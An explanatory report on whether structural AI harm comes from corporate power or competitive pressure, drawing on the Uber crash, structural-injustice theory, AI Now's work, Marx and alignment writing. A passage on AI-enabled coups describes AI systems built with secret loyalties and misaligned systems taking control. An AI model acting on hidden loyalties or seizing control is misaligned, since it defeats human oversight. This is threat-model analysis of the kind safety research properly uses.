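# Corporate power and competitive pressure as explanations of structural AI harm

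## What a structural explanation is and how two of them can be told apart

Structural harm comes from how actors and institutions are arranged, and would persist even if any one actor behaved better. Possible examples in artificial intelligence (AI) include hasty releases of unsafe products, layoffs and rising rents. Some writers, including those at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, attribute such harm to who owns key resources, who depends on them and who writes the rules. This report calls that the political-economy explanation. Others, many of them in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend), attribute it to rivalry in which actors who show restraint lose ground or disappear. This is the competitive-selection explanation, and the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* is one example. The right remedy depends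 on which explanation is correct. Breaking up a dominant firm should help if the firm's power causes the harm, but could make matters worse if competitive pressure causes it.

A fatal crash in early 2018 fits both explanations. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

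A writer who favours competitive selection would argue that a team with a cautious, jerky car would have fallen behind, lost its funding and been replaced by a less cautious team. A writer who favours political economy would point out that the chief executive could close the unit, that the engineers' jobs depended on that decision, and that people crossing the road had no say. Both would accept the same facts but disagree over whether Uber's management could have accepted a slower, safer car and stayed in business.

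### Accident, misuse and structure

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe used the crash to challenge AI policy analysts' habit of sorting risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Each category directs attention to a single agent at the end of a causal chain, either the malicious user whose access someone should have blocked or the engineer who should have taken more care. They added a third perspective, structure, for situations in which the level of risk would stay basically the same even if one agent changed. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

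On their account, AI and structures influence each other. AI can alter the structure. For example, if better data processing let one state track another's hidden missile submarines, the second state would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, even though no system had failed and nobody had misused one. Existing structures also shape AI, as they did at Uber. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gave another example when he said that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed.

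Google DeepMind has since adopted nearly the same test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. The paper leaves these risks out of its plan because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to supply. The category's boundaries are unclear, as the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes, and the Uber crash, for example, was also an accident.

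### Who could have changed it

Philosophers had studied the same problem as structural injustice. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother and sales clerk who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Most of the housing near her work is family homes, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a small flat forty-five minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a car for the commute. She then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She faces homelessness, although nobody in the story has broken a rule.

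Young uses "structure" to mean the relations among social positions, such as renter, landlord and zoning official, that set what each person can do. People acting from these positions jointly produce results that none of them intended, and those results become the conditions under which everyone acts next. It is also hard to trace a particular harm to a particular person's action. Someone who buys a renovated city flat may know that such purchases push out poorer renters, but nobody can show that their own purchase pushed out Sandy.

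A structural harm need not be an injustice. Jonathan Wolff, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), gives the example of households that pollute the air by burning fallen wood from the forest. Each household acts in its own interest and all of them suffer, but arguably none has wronged another. "Structural harm" is therefore a broader term than "structural injustice", and it leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

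In the same collection the political theorist Maeve McKeown objects that Young's account hides differences of power. Structures reward some conduct and penalise other conduct, she argues, but they do not force anyone's hand, and powerful agents have more "elbow room" than the rest. She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

- **Pure:** nobody intends or can foresee the injustice, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it.
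- **Avoidable:** the outcome is foreseeable, and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to.
- **Deliberate:** powerful agents could remedy the injustice and instead maintain it, because they benefit.

McKeown reclassifies Young's housing case as the avoidable kind, because governments know of remedies that work. For example, a legal-aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. Her example of the deliberate kind is sweatshop labour, because multinational clothing companies lobby to keep it cheap. She offers only climate change as a possible example of the pure kind, and she doubts that any true case exists.

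Avoidable and deliberate injustices fit the definition of structural harm even though a single powerful actor could end them, because that actor would have to change the arrangement, not just behave better within it. A landlord who lowers one rent behaves better, but the next person in Sandy's position still finds nowhere to live. A government that pays for enough housing changes the positions of both landlords and tenants.

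The competitive-selection explanation is closer to the pure kind. If a rival replaces every firm that holds back, no firm can remedy the harm, and blaming one is misplaced. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, expressed this intuition in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that to him "structural" suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The explanation fits the pure kind only loosely, since many who hold it think governments could bind all the firms at once. The political-economy explanation is closer to the avoidable and deliberate kinds, because it starts from owners who benefit from the arrangement and could change it.

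*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) finds features of both the pure and the avoidable kind in one AI case, the contest for top scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. It argues that the contest draws researchers' labour towards goals that rich laboratories set and sidelines work on less widely used languages. No single actor created the contest and most participants mean well, as in the pure kind. But the harms are no longer unforeseeable, and the leading laboratories could change the system from which they gain, so the paper classes the case as avoidable. It gives good evidence that the laboratories have influence. For instance, OpenAI funded a difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and agreed with its creator to keep the partnership quiet until the company had a new model to announce. The evidence that a laboratory could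 leave the contest without serious loss is weaker. The paper observes that researchers who refuse to compete on benchmarks suffer professionally, but it does not examine what a company would lose.

### Externalities and the prisoner's dilemma

Both explanations rely on externalities, which are effects of an action that fall on others, so the actor leaves them out of the decision. The wood-burning household considers its own warmth but not the harm to its neighbours' lungs. Externalities can also be benefits. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society at large receives the benefit, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Externalities can exist without competition, as when a monopolist pollutes a river.

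The prisoner's dilemma adds a rival: each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two AI firms each choose between testing a model fully and releasing it early. The numbers are invented profits, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

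If firm B tests, firm A earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 2 by releasing early and 1 by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing early whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release early and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both tested. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, can change this outcome. A fine of 2 for early release cuts A's 4 to 2 and its 2 to 0, so A now earns more by testing whatever B does. The same is true for B. Both firms then test and earn 3 each, which gives each a reason to ask for the rule.

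Now suppose that both firms earn 5 when both release early, because customers bear the losses from failures. Early release is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so an observer would see the same conduct. But the firms are no longer in a dilemma, because they do better when both release early than when both test. The public bears the losses, and both firms have reason to oppose a rule they would have welcomed before. Much of the dispute between the two explanations is about which set of payoffs describes a given industry and who could set them.

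### Incentive effects and selection effects

Competition can spread careless conduct through two mechanisms. In an incentive effect, an actor changes its behaviour because it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. In a selection effect, the population changes because careful actors shrink or exit, even if no actor changes its behaviour. If five of ten firms are careful, for example, those five may cut their testing, or they may close and five careless newcomers may take their place. The industry looks the same in both cases, and we can learn which happened only from records that follow each firm over time.

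Economists have kept such records for concrete. In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) asked whether ready-mix concrete plants in more competitive markets are more productive because competition makes managers work harder or because it drives out unproductive plants. Backus found no evidence that more competitive markets were more likely to drive out unproductive plants; competition seemed to raise productivity directly. Imahie, Nishida and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in Japan, where the law permits concrete cartels. When a cartel collapsed, productivity rose, and the gain came from changes inside existing plants, not from plants closing or demand shifting to better ones.

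Both studies concern productivity in a single trade, so they are weak evidence about how AI companies treat safety. But they do show that competition can change conduct substantially without eliminating any competitors. Evidence that firms cut corners under pressure therefore doesn't establish that careful firms fail. The distinction also matters for judging how trapped a firm is, because an incentive effect works through expectations, and a firm can overestimate how much restraint would hurt it. Conduct also may not revert once the pressure lifts. Imahie and colleagues found that forming a cartel had no effect on productivity.

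### How the two explanations relate

The explanations may be rivals. For a particular harm, either the actor could have held back and borne the losses or it could not, so evidence for one answer counts against the other.

Corporate power and competitive pressure may also work at different levels, with power setting the terms of competition and competition driving what people do under them. On this reading, executives at Uber made a unit's survival depend on visible progress, and its engineers then raced to show it. Someone who accepts this need not choose between the explanations, but must say whether a remedy should change the terms of competition or restrain the people competing.

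One explanation may also contain the other. McKeown, drawing on the sociologist Douglas Porpora, treats profit-seeking as an interest that comes with the capitalist's position and that capitalists experience as a law they must obey. On this view, competition is part of how ownership works, much as it was for Marx. Conversely, if firms that gather capital and political influence outlast firms that do not, concentrated power is a product of competitive selection. Saeri and colleagues describe one step in such a process, in which developers at a competitive disadvantage are tempted to press governments for weaker regulation. Political-economy writers would call the result regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

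Expert opinion gives some reason to treat the two explanations separately. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts placed "competitive dynamics" and "power centralization" among the five most severe of 24 risks. If companies and governments carried on as before, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6 per cent for competition and 18 per cent for power. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimates fell to 7 per cent for competition and 11 per cent for power.

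The experts thus expected ordinary policy to do more against racing than against concentration. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting figures have more room to fall, but the figure for competition started lower and still fell further. The survey supports little beyond this. It did not define the countermeasures, so respondents may have imagined different policies. Its category for power also covered concentration caused by AI, whereas the political-economy explanation treats power as a cause.

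### Five questions to put to a case

1. **Does harm grow or shrink as rivals multiply?** If competition is the cause, more rivals should mean thinner margins, more pressure and more harm. If the cause is market power, the ability to set prices or terms without losing most customers, workers or suppliers to rivals, then more rivals should give those people somewhere else to go, and harm should shrink. A count of firms misleads when all the newcomers rely on the same supplier or investor, because power has not dispersed. It is also of little use when the law or the level of demand changed at the same time.

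2. **Did the actor have discretion?** Discretion is room to act differently without losing one's position. Large profits, secure control of the company or an earlier refusal that cost little would all favour the political-economy explanation. The competitive-selection explanation predicts that restraint soon costs an actor its funding, its customers or its place. An actor's own statement that it had no choice does not discriminate, since a trapped firm and a comfortable one would both make it.

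3. **When one actor refuses, does another step in?** Quick replacement, with the harm continuing at about the same level, is what competitive selection predicts. On the political-economy view, refusal by someone who controls a scarce resource should leave a gap that others cannot easily fill. The difficult cases are those in which a powerful buyer arranges the replacement. A clothing brand that moves its orders when one factory raises wages is using its power to make factories compete, and both explanations would predict the move.

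4. **Do owners lose too?** In a prisoner's dilemma they do, and they should welcome a common rule. Where owners gain and others pay, as in the version with profits of 5, the political-economy explanation fits better and owners should resist the rule. The answer settles little when the harm is so large that it would eventually reach everyone, or when owners profit for years before they lose. Nor does a firm's support for regulation prove that it is caught in a dilemma, because a costly rule can also keep smaller rivals out.

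5. **What changed the outcome, where anything did?** Competitive selection predicts that one actor's restraint will fail and that a limit on all competitors will work. Political economy predicts that outcomes change when the balance of power does, for example after workers form a union, a court breaks up a firm or the state offers an alternative to what the firm sells. Many laws do both at once, binding every competitor and strengthening the people who were being harmed. In those cases it helps to know who campaigned for the law, who fought it, and whether any firm had changed its conduct before the law obliged the rest to follow. If nothing has changed the outcome, either explanation can account for the failure.

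## The political-economy explanation: ownership, dependence and control of the rules

In *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) set out the political-economy explanation of AI at length. They treat the usefulness of ChatGPT as a side issue and ask whether the power of its maker, OpenAI, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. They describe a cycle that begins with a few firms owning the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. Researchers, start-ups and governments come to depend on those firms, which can then shape research and law. Companies and public agencies use the resulting systems on people who cannot refuse, and the firms use the gains to increase their control.

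### From ownership to control

The loop began around 2012, when researchers found that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and more computing power, or "compute". The large technology firms already had both, and they hired the people who knew how to use them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent compute to others through their cloud services. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took between 30 and 40 per cent of the country's cloud spending, according to the Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*. The same firms can also reach customers through products they already own. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software that companies already buy.

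Start-ups need what these firms own. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the report's chapter on the market, uses Microsoft's early deal with OpenAI as its main example. OpenAI got cloud computing at a fraction of the usual price. In return, it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave up a share of its future revenue, which was 20 per cent in 2025. Part of Microsoft's investment therefore came back as fees. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival among the start-ups, made its own deals with Google and Amazon. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that presents itself as an alternative, turned out to depend almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft.

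Dependence on companies gives them influence over the rules. Researchers from company laboratories dominate the main machine-learning conferences, so much of the field's agenda follows company interests. The report's most detailed legal example is electricity. Data-centre developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, so forecasts count some demand more than once. Companies cite those forecasts when they press governments to bring more power stations online quickly. Utilities also offer them special rates in contracts that regulators tend to approve without opposition, and many of the details are hidden from the public.

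Ordinary electricity customers pay for some of this and have no other supplier to switch to. In Georgia, six increases in less than two years raised bills by 37 per cent, which the chapter attributes to demand from data centres. That overstates the role of data centres, since customers were also paying for fuel and for the Vogtle nuclear plant, which opened years late and billions of dollars over budget. Brennan and colleagues write that AI is predominantly used "on us, not by us", and they see the same lack of choice where banks, employers and immigration authorities use it to judge people.

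The gains pay for the next round of building. Large technology firms spent more than $180 billion on data centres in 2024, and four of them expected to spend $300 billion in 2025. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* cites a Washington Post estimate of $700 billion in AI capital spending for 2026.

The evidence for the loop is uneven. Contracts and company filings show who owns what and who depends on whom. It is harder to show that the largest firms' power causes the harm, because an immigration authority could buy an equally bad system from a small supplier.

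### What has changed since 2025

Some of the report's market claims were soon out of date. In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none in prospect. They also thought OpenAI was unlikely to gain much from ChatGPT's large user base. OpenAI's finance chief later said the company's annualised revenue for 2025 was above $20 billion. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August. These figures do not show that either company was profitable, but they show that many customers were willing to pay.

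Claims that AI lacks useful applications have held up no better. The report cited research from 2022 to show that AI often fails at basic tasks, but leading models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI, so the claim that it is used "on us, not by us" no longer describes the technology as a whole, though it still describes systems that screen job applicants.

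The claim about dependence has held up better. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in October 2025, Microsoft took a stake of about 27 per cent and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Brennan and colleagues underestimated what the start-ups could sell, but they were closer to right about how much of the money would go to the owners of compute.

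The courts have done less than Brennan and colleagues hoped. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the Justice Department asked for a forced sale of its Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge declined to order the sale, partly because AI companies such as OpenAI had begun to compete with Google for the same users. Brennan and colleagues instead took OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome as a sign that even the best-known start-up lacked its own route to the public. Both readings can be true, since a company can compete with Google for users while depending on other companies to reach them.

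### Research, extraction and the direction of technology

The argument's claims about research come from Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded AI Now and now runs the messaging service Signal. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Whittaker argued that the advances after 2012 owed more to concentrated data and compute than to new ideas, so academics needed access to companies' resources to keep up. A professor who needs a company's computers or funding has reason to avoid questions the company dislikes, even if nobody forbids them. Whittaker compared this with the US military's influence over American universities during the Cold War. In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Their figure measures where the resources went, not how far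 researchers changed their questions or conclusions.

Kate Crawford, AI Now's other co-founder, added the idea of extraction. *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces the technology back to a lithium mine in Nevada, to poorly paid workers who label data, and to police photographs that researchers used to test face recognition without the consent of the people pictured. On this account, much of the harm happens before anyone uses the finished system and falls on people who may never be customers. The argument is only partly specific to AI, because phones and electric cars need lithium too.

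In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise everyone's wages. It does so only when new technology creates new work for people and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Britain's early textile factories made their owners rich, but workers' incomes barely rose for most of a century while their hours grew longer. Conditions improved after workers gained unions and votes, and after industries such as the railways created many new kinds of job. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that elites steer technology partly by convincing everyone else that what suits the elites is progress.

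O'Sullivan makes a similar argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* about warnings that AI could destroy humanity. He argues that company leaders present themselves as the technology's only responsible guardians by giving such warnings while building it. This shifts attention from present complaints, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers, to future catastrophes that the companies offer to prevent.

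Acemoglu and Johnson's thesis holds only if someone can choose how technology is designed. If a company that designed AI to assist workers would lose its market to one that designed AI to replace them, its owners would have little choice, however rich they were. Acemoglu and Johnson's historical cases show that laws and unions changed the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that any single employer could have done so alone.

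### Monopoly, capital or hierarchy

Writers who explain structural AI harm mainly by power disagree about whose power is responsible. The most familiar version of this explanation blames monopoly. *The AI Data Center Race and Big Tech Monopoly Power* (Mitchell and Farrell, 2026) describes the construction of data centres as a speculative race among Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to control AI and extend the power they already have. Calling it a race is awkward for the monopoly explanation, because it means that the supposed monopolists are competing hard with one another. Defenders of the explanation can reply that the four companies are competing to own something everyone else will need, and that this kind of rivalry does little to help a household with a rising electricity bill.

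In a second version, the cause is capital itself, with or without a monopoly. Butterick, a lawyer who is helping to sue several AI companies, argues that AI can damage democracy without a malfunction or a villain, because AI that works adds to the existing concentration of wealth. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, engineers at the University of California, Davis developed a tomato harvester that was very productive but too expensive for most growers, and those without it could not compete. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. This was a selection effect, but survival depended on access to capital. No monopolist was responsible, since hundreds of growers remained.

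The third version starts from racial or colonial hierarchy. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, compared 91 research papers with 28 articles, reports and opinion pieces for the public. The public pieces traced harm to historical and systemic forces, while the research papers mostly traced it to biased datasets and recommended technical fixes. The comparison does not establish which explanation is right. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac make the colonial form of the argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020), citing Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker.

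These versions make different predictions. Suppose a court split a dominant AI company into five. If monopoly caused the harm, customers and workers should soon get better terms. If capital caused it, little would change, because the five smaller companies would still have to satisfy investors. Now suppose the employees took over all five. If capital was the cause, the harm should shrink. If racial hierarchy was the cause, the same groups could go on suffering under the new owners. Brennan and colleagues draw on all three versions, which makes their account broader but harder to test.

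### Marx's "coercive laws"

An explanation that blames capital can also include competition, which was central to Karl Marx's account. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx argued that factory owners worked people to exhaustion because competition confronted each of them with "external coercive laws", regardless of their good or ill will. The economist Giulio Palermo collects the main passages in *Power, competition and the free trader vulgaris* (2014). Once one owner introduces a cheaper method, the others must copy it or leave the market. Each has to keep growing to survive, and the larger firms absorb the smaller ones. Competition therefore tends to produce monopoly, and even the largest firms remain exposed to competition.

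Marx had evidence that owners felt trapped. A footnote in the same volume records that 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned in 1863 for a law on child labour. They deplored the practice but said no agreement among manufacturers could stop it. Owners in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to ask for a common rule, as these firms did.

Palermo (2019), in *Power*, argues that workers face compulsion even in a perfectly competitive market. They can leave any particular employer but must then find another, because they have nothing to sell except their labour. Economists usually treat power as a failure of competition, since perfect competition would let anyone leave a bad bargain for an equally good alternative. In Palermo's account, the compulsion comes from the division between people who own the means of production and people who do not. It logically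 precedes competition between firms, which brings it into each workplace. He illustrates this with the workers' cooperative, which has no boss but must still meet market prices, so its members end up imposing on themselves much of the discipline that an owner would have imposed.

In *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, Arnold writes from the Marxist side that an owner who does not hold down wages or speed up work will go out of business and be replaced by one who does. A defender of competitive selection could say the same. If Arnold is right, part of the contrast between the two explanations disappears. Evidence that a firm had no discretion, or that a rival quickly replaced it, would then fit both explanations and could not be used to choose between them.

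The two explanations still differ, first over the source of the pressure. Palermo accepts that competition exists wherever there are markets and private property, but he holds that it becomes a general form of coercion only under capitalism, where most people must sell their labour. Competitive selection can arise from any rivalry, including one between states or publicly owned laboratories. A reckless race between two public laboratories with no investors would therefore support the selection explanation. Palermo could reply that both laboratories still belonged to a capitalist world, but he would then need to explain how investors or the sale of labour had driven that race.

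The two views also differ about who gains from competition. Competition threatens individual owners, but on Marx's account owners as a class benefit when workers compete with one another for jobs. On that account, we would expect owners to welcome some common rules, as the potters did, and resist others, such as laws that strengthen unions. A simple prisoner's dilemma between firms gives no reason to expect that difference.

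Arnold also allows that employers have some discretion. He says the market may dictate wages and methods, but it does not make a boss harass employees or press them to support a political cause. It is unclear whether AI safety testing is more like wages, where competition puts generous firms at a disadvantage, or more like harassment, which the boss is free to stop. Palermo's argument does not affect the monopoly version, because that version holds that dominant firms could behave better and remain in business.

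### Alignment writers who put power first

Some AI alignment writers begin their account of structural harm with power, though competition is the more common starting point. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because their money comes from oil rather than taxpayers. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they need them to work. If AI did nearly all the work, that reason would disappear, and whoever controlled the AI would gain more by investing in machines than by investing in people. In the podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Drago discusses the same process inside firms as "pyramid replacement", in which a company automates its junior posts first and works upwards.

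In AI Now's account, Brennan and colleagues think the public is weak because it depends on a few firms, whereas Drago and Laine fear that the public will become weak because the firms and the state no longer depend on it. Drago and Laine also include competition in their explanation, describing a trillion-dollar race to automate all work.

One objection is that voters could tax the owners of AI. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept a large share of the proceeds. Butterick gives a reason to doubt this objection: people who lose their economic importance tend to lose political importance too. Norway is only a partial test of that claim, because most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the discovery.

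Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply similar reasoning to force. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and they can refuse an order. AI systems better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove that check. The authors describe three ways in which this might happen:

- A head of state or company leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
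- Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people go on to use.
- A few people inside a company or government keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves.

The last danger grows when one project is far ahead of the rest, or when a few people control the leading project. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share access to their most advanced systems with several parties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. In their view, a single careful project with no close rivals would be an especially good place from which to seize power, whereas someone who mainly fears competition might prefer such a project.

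One commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* connected this danger with the usual concern of alignment research, that AI systems might themselves take control. People attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to check them, so the attempt might give misaligned systems a chance to take control. Like the intelligence curse, the coup argument is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. Its best support is the many rulers in history who fell when their soldiers stopped obeying.

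### What would count against the view

*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies profit from controlling compute if it stays scarce, and from lower costs and growing demand if it becomes cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. A week later, as investors took in the news, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The chapter takes this as a sign that cheap models help whoever owns the products and the data centres. This reading is plausible, but the firms' gains cannot test the theory if it predicts that they will gain either way.

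A defender can answer that the firms really have hedged, much as a landlord can profit whichever shop rents the building. The view can also be tested, because it would be hard to defend if start-ups could change suppliers at little cost, or if cloud companies bore the whole loss on data centres that nobody needed.

The record is mixed on some of these points. OpenAI was free of its exclusive deal with Microsoft by early 2025, and *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* itself describes their relationship since then as mutual dependence. Owning the most compute has not guaranteed the best models either. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, and Amazon used Anthropic's Claude for the new version of its Alexa voice assistant. But both companies own shares in the start-ups they rely on, so they profit when those start-ups do well.

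Some company researchers have published sharp criticism of AI, which also counts against Whittaker's claim about research. The paper by Smith and colleagues has six authors, two of whom work at Google Research, and *Decolonial AI* has three, two of whom worked at DeepMind, which Google owns. The likely reply is that companies tolerate criticism until it threatens a product. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business. Gebru says the company fired her, and Google called it a resignation. One case cannot establish the pattern, but comparing the papers companies block with those they allow could.

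Restraint is harder for the view to explain. O'Sullivan dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on safety as "safety theatre" and treats talk of less careful rivals as an excuse for speed. If we explain caution as theatre and speed as greed, nothing a company does could count against the theory. A more careful version would specify when to expect restraint from powerful firms. They might hold back because large profits let them afford it, because employees or governments force them to, or because the resulting standard burdens smaller rivals. Each of these reasons should leave evidence. It would count against the view if a powerful firm gave up a large sum when nobody was pressing it to and no rival was harmed. It would also count against the view if a rich firm kept a safeguard for years and dropped it only when a less careful competitor began to take its customers.

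O'Sullivan's strongest case is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal authority to remove him and said that he had not been candid with it. Many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board but supplied most of the company's money and computing, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that capital outranks formal authority, and the episode is good evidence that the board had less control than its legal powers implied. But Microsoft's offer worked because Microsoft could have rebuilt the company in-house. It was a powerful buyer threatening to replace its supplier, like the clothing brand that moves its orders to another factory, and both explanations would predict that.

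AI Now itself cites competition when discussing the companies that buy AI. According to *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, firms across the economy force AI into their work because they feel that any competitive company must have an "AI strategy". This pressure is an incentive effect, though large technology firms' advertising and control of software may add to it. A manufacturer with no stake in cloud computing would have little reason to feel the pressure unless it also feared losing ground to other manufacturers.

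## The competitive-selection explanation: actors who hold back are replaced

Writers who favour the competitive-selection explanation think a manufacturer that does not adopt AI is right to fear losing customers to a firm that does. If so, persuading one owner to behave better achieves little. How much this pressure matters depends on how large the adopting firm's advantage is and how quickly other firms copy it.

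### Moloch and the fish farms

Many alignment writers know the idea from "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children. Alexander used the name for competition that makes people give up things they value, even though they would all prefer to stop.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. That farm earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and the lake ends up as dirty as before.

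This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, and it works entirely through incentives, since no farm has to close. Later writers have modelled similar traps for AI companies racing to release products, and Falk and Tsoukalas have modelled one for employers automating jobs. Another of Alexander's examples works through selection. Rats that reach an empty island have plenty of food and time to make art. Once the island is full, rats that spend all their time looking for food leave more young, and after enough generations no rat makes art, even if no individual rat ever gave it up.

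Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need to please customers or voters could all hold this process back. Spare resources give actors discretion, so rats on a half-empty island can make art and still survive, and a very profitable company may be able to afford caution. Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI with humane values, powerful enough to end destructive competition altogether.

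Allan Dafoe developed a related idea in a more scholarly way in "On Technological Determinism" (2015), before he wrote about structural risks from AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Scholars mostly used the term as a criticism, because people choose which machines to build and how to use them. Dafoe argued that both sides could be right at different scales. People may have real choices in a particular place and decade, but over long periods economic and military competition favours societies that adopt effective technology.

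Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. The shogun's government fell fifteen years later, and its successors built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. The country survived by changing, which is an incentive effect, but the government that had kept it closed was replaced, which is selection. Whether a case counts as selection can therefore depend on whether we follow countries or governments or, in business, companies or their managers.

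### Natural selection without biology

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, turned the comparison with evolution into an explicit argument. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relied on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Wherever they hold, natural selection occurs, with or without genes:

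- **Variation:** members of the population differ. Companies, armies and private users adapt AI systems to different goals and give them different limits. Firms also differ in how much they let AI decide without a person checking.
- **Retention:** later members resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and training methods, and one AI system can imitate another. Firms preserve their habits in software, manuals and the training of new staff.
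- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of a cheap and accurate AI system, and rival developers copy it. A firm that wins customers can expand.

Hendrycks illustrates the process with web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had an advantage because some websites required it and users could not remove it from their computers. But the browser became slow and insecure as the web developed, people moved to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same technology as Chrome. This shift is an example of selection, but ownership influenced it throughout. Microsoft's monopoly kept a poor browser in use for years, and Google could advertise Chrome on its own search page.

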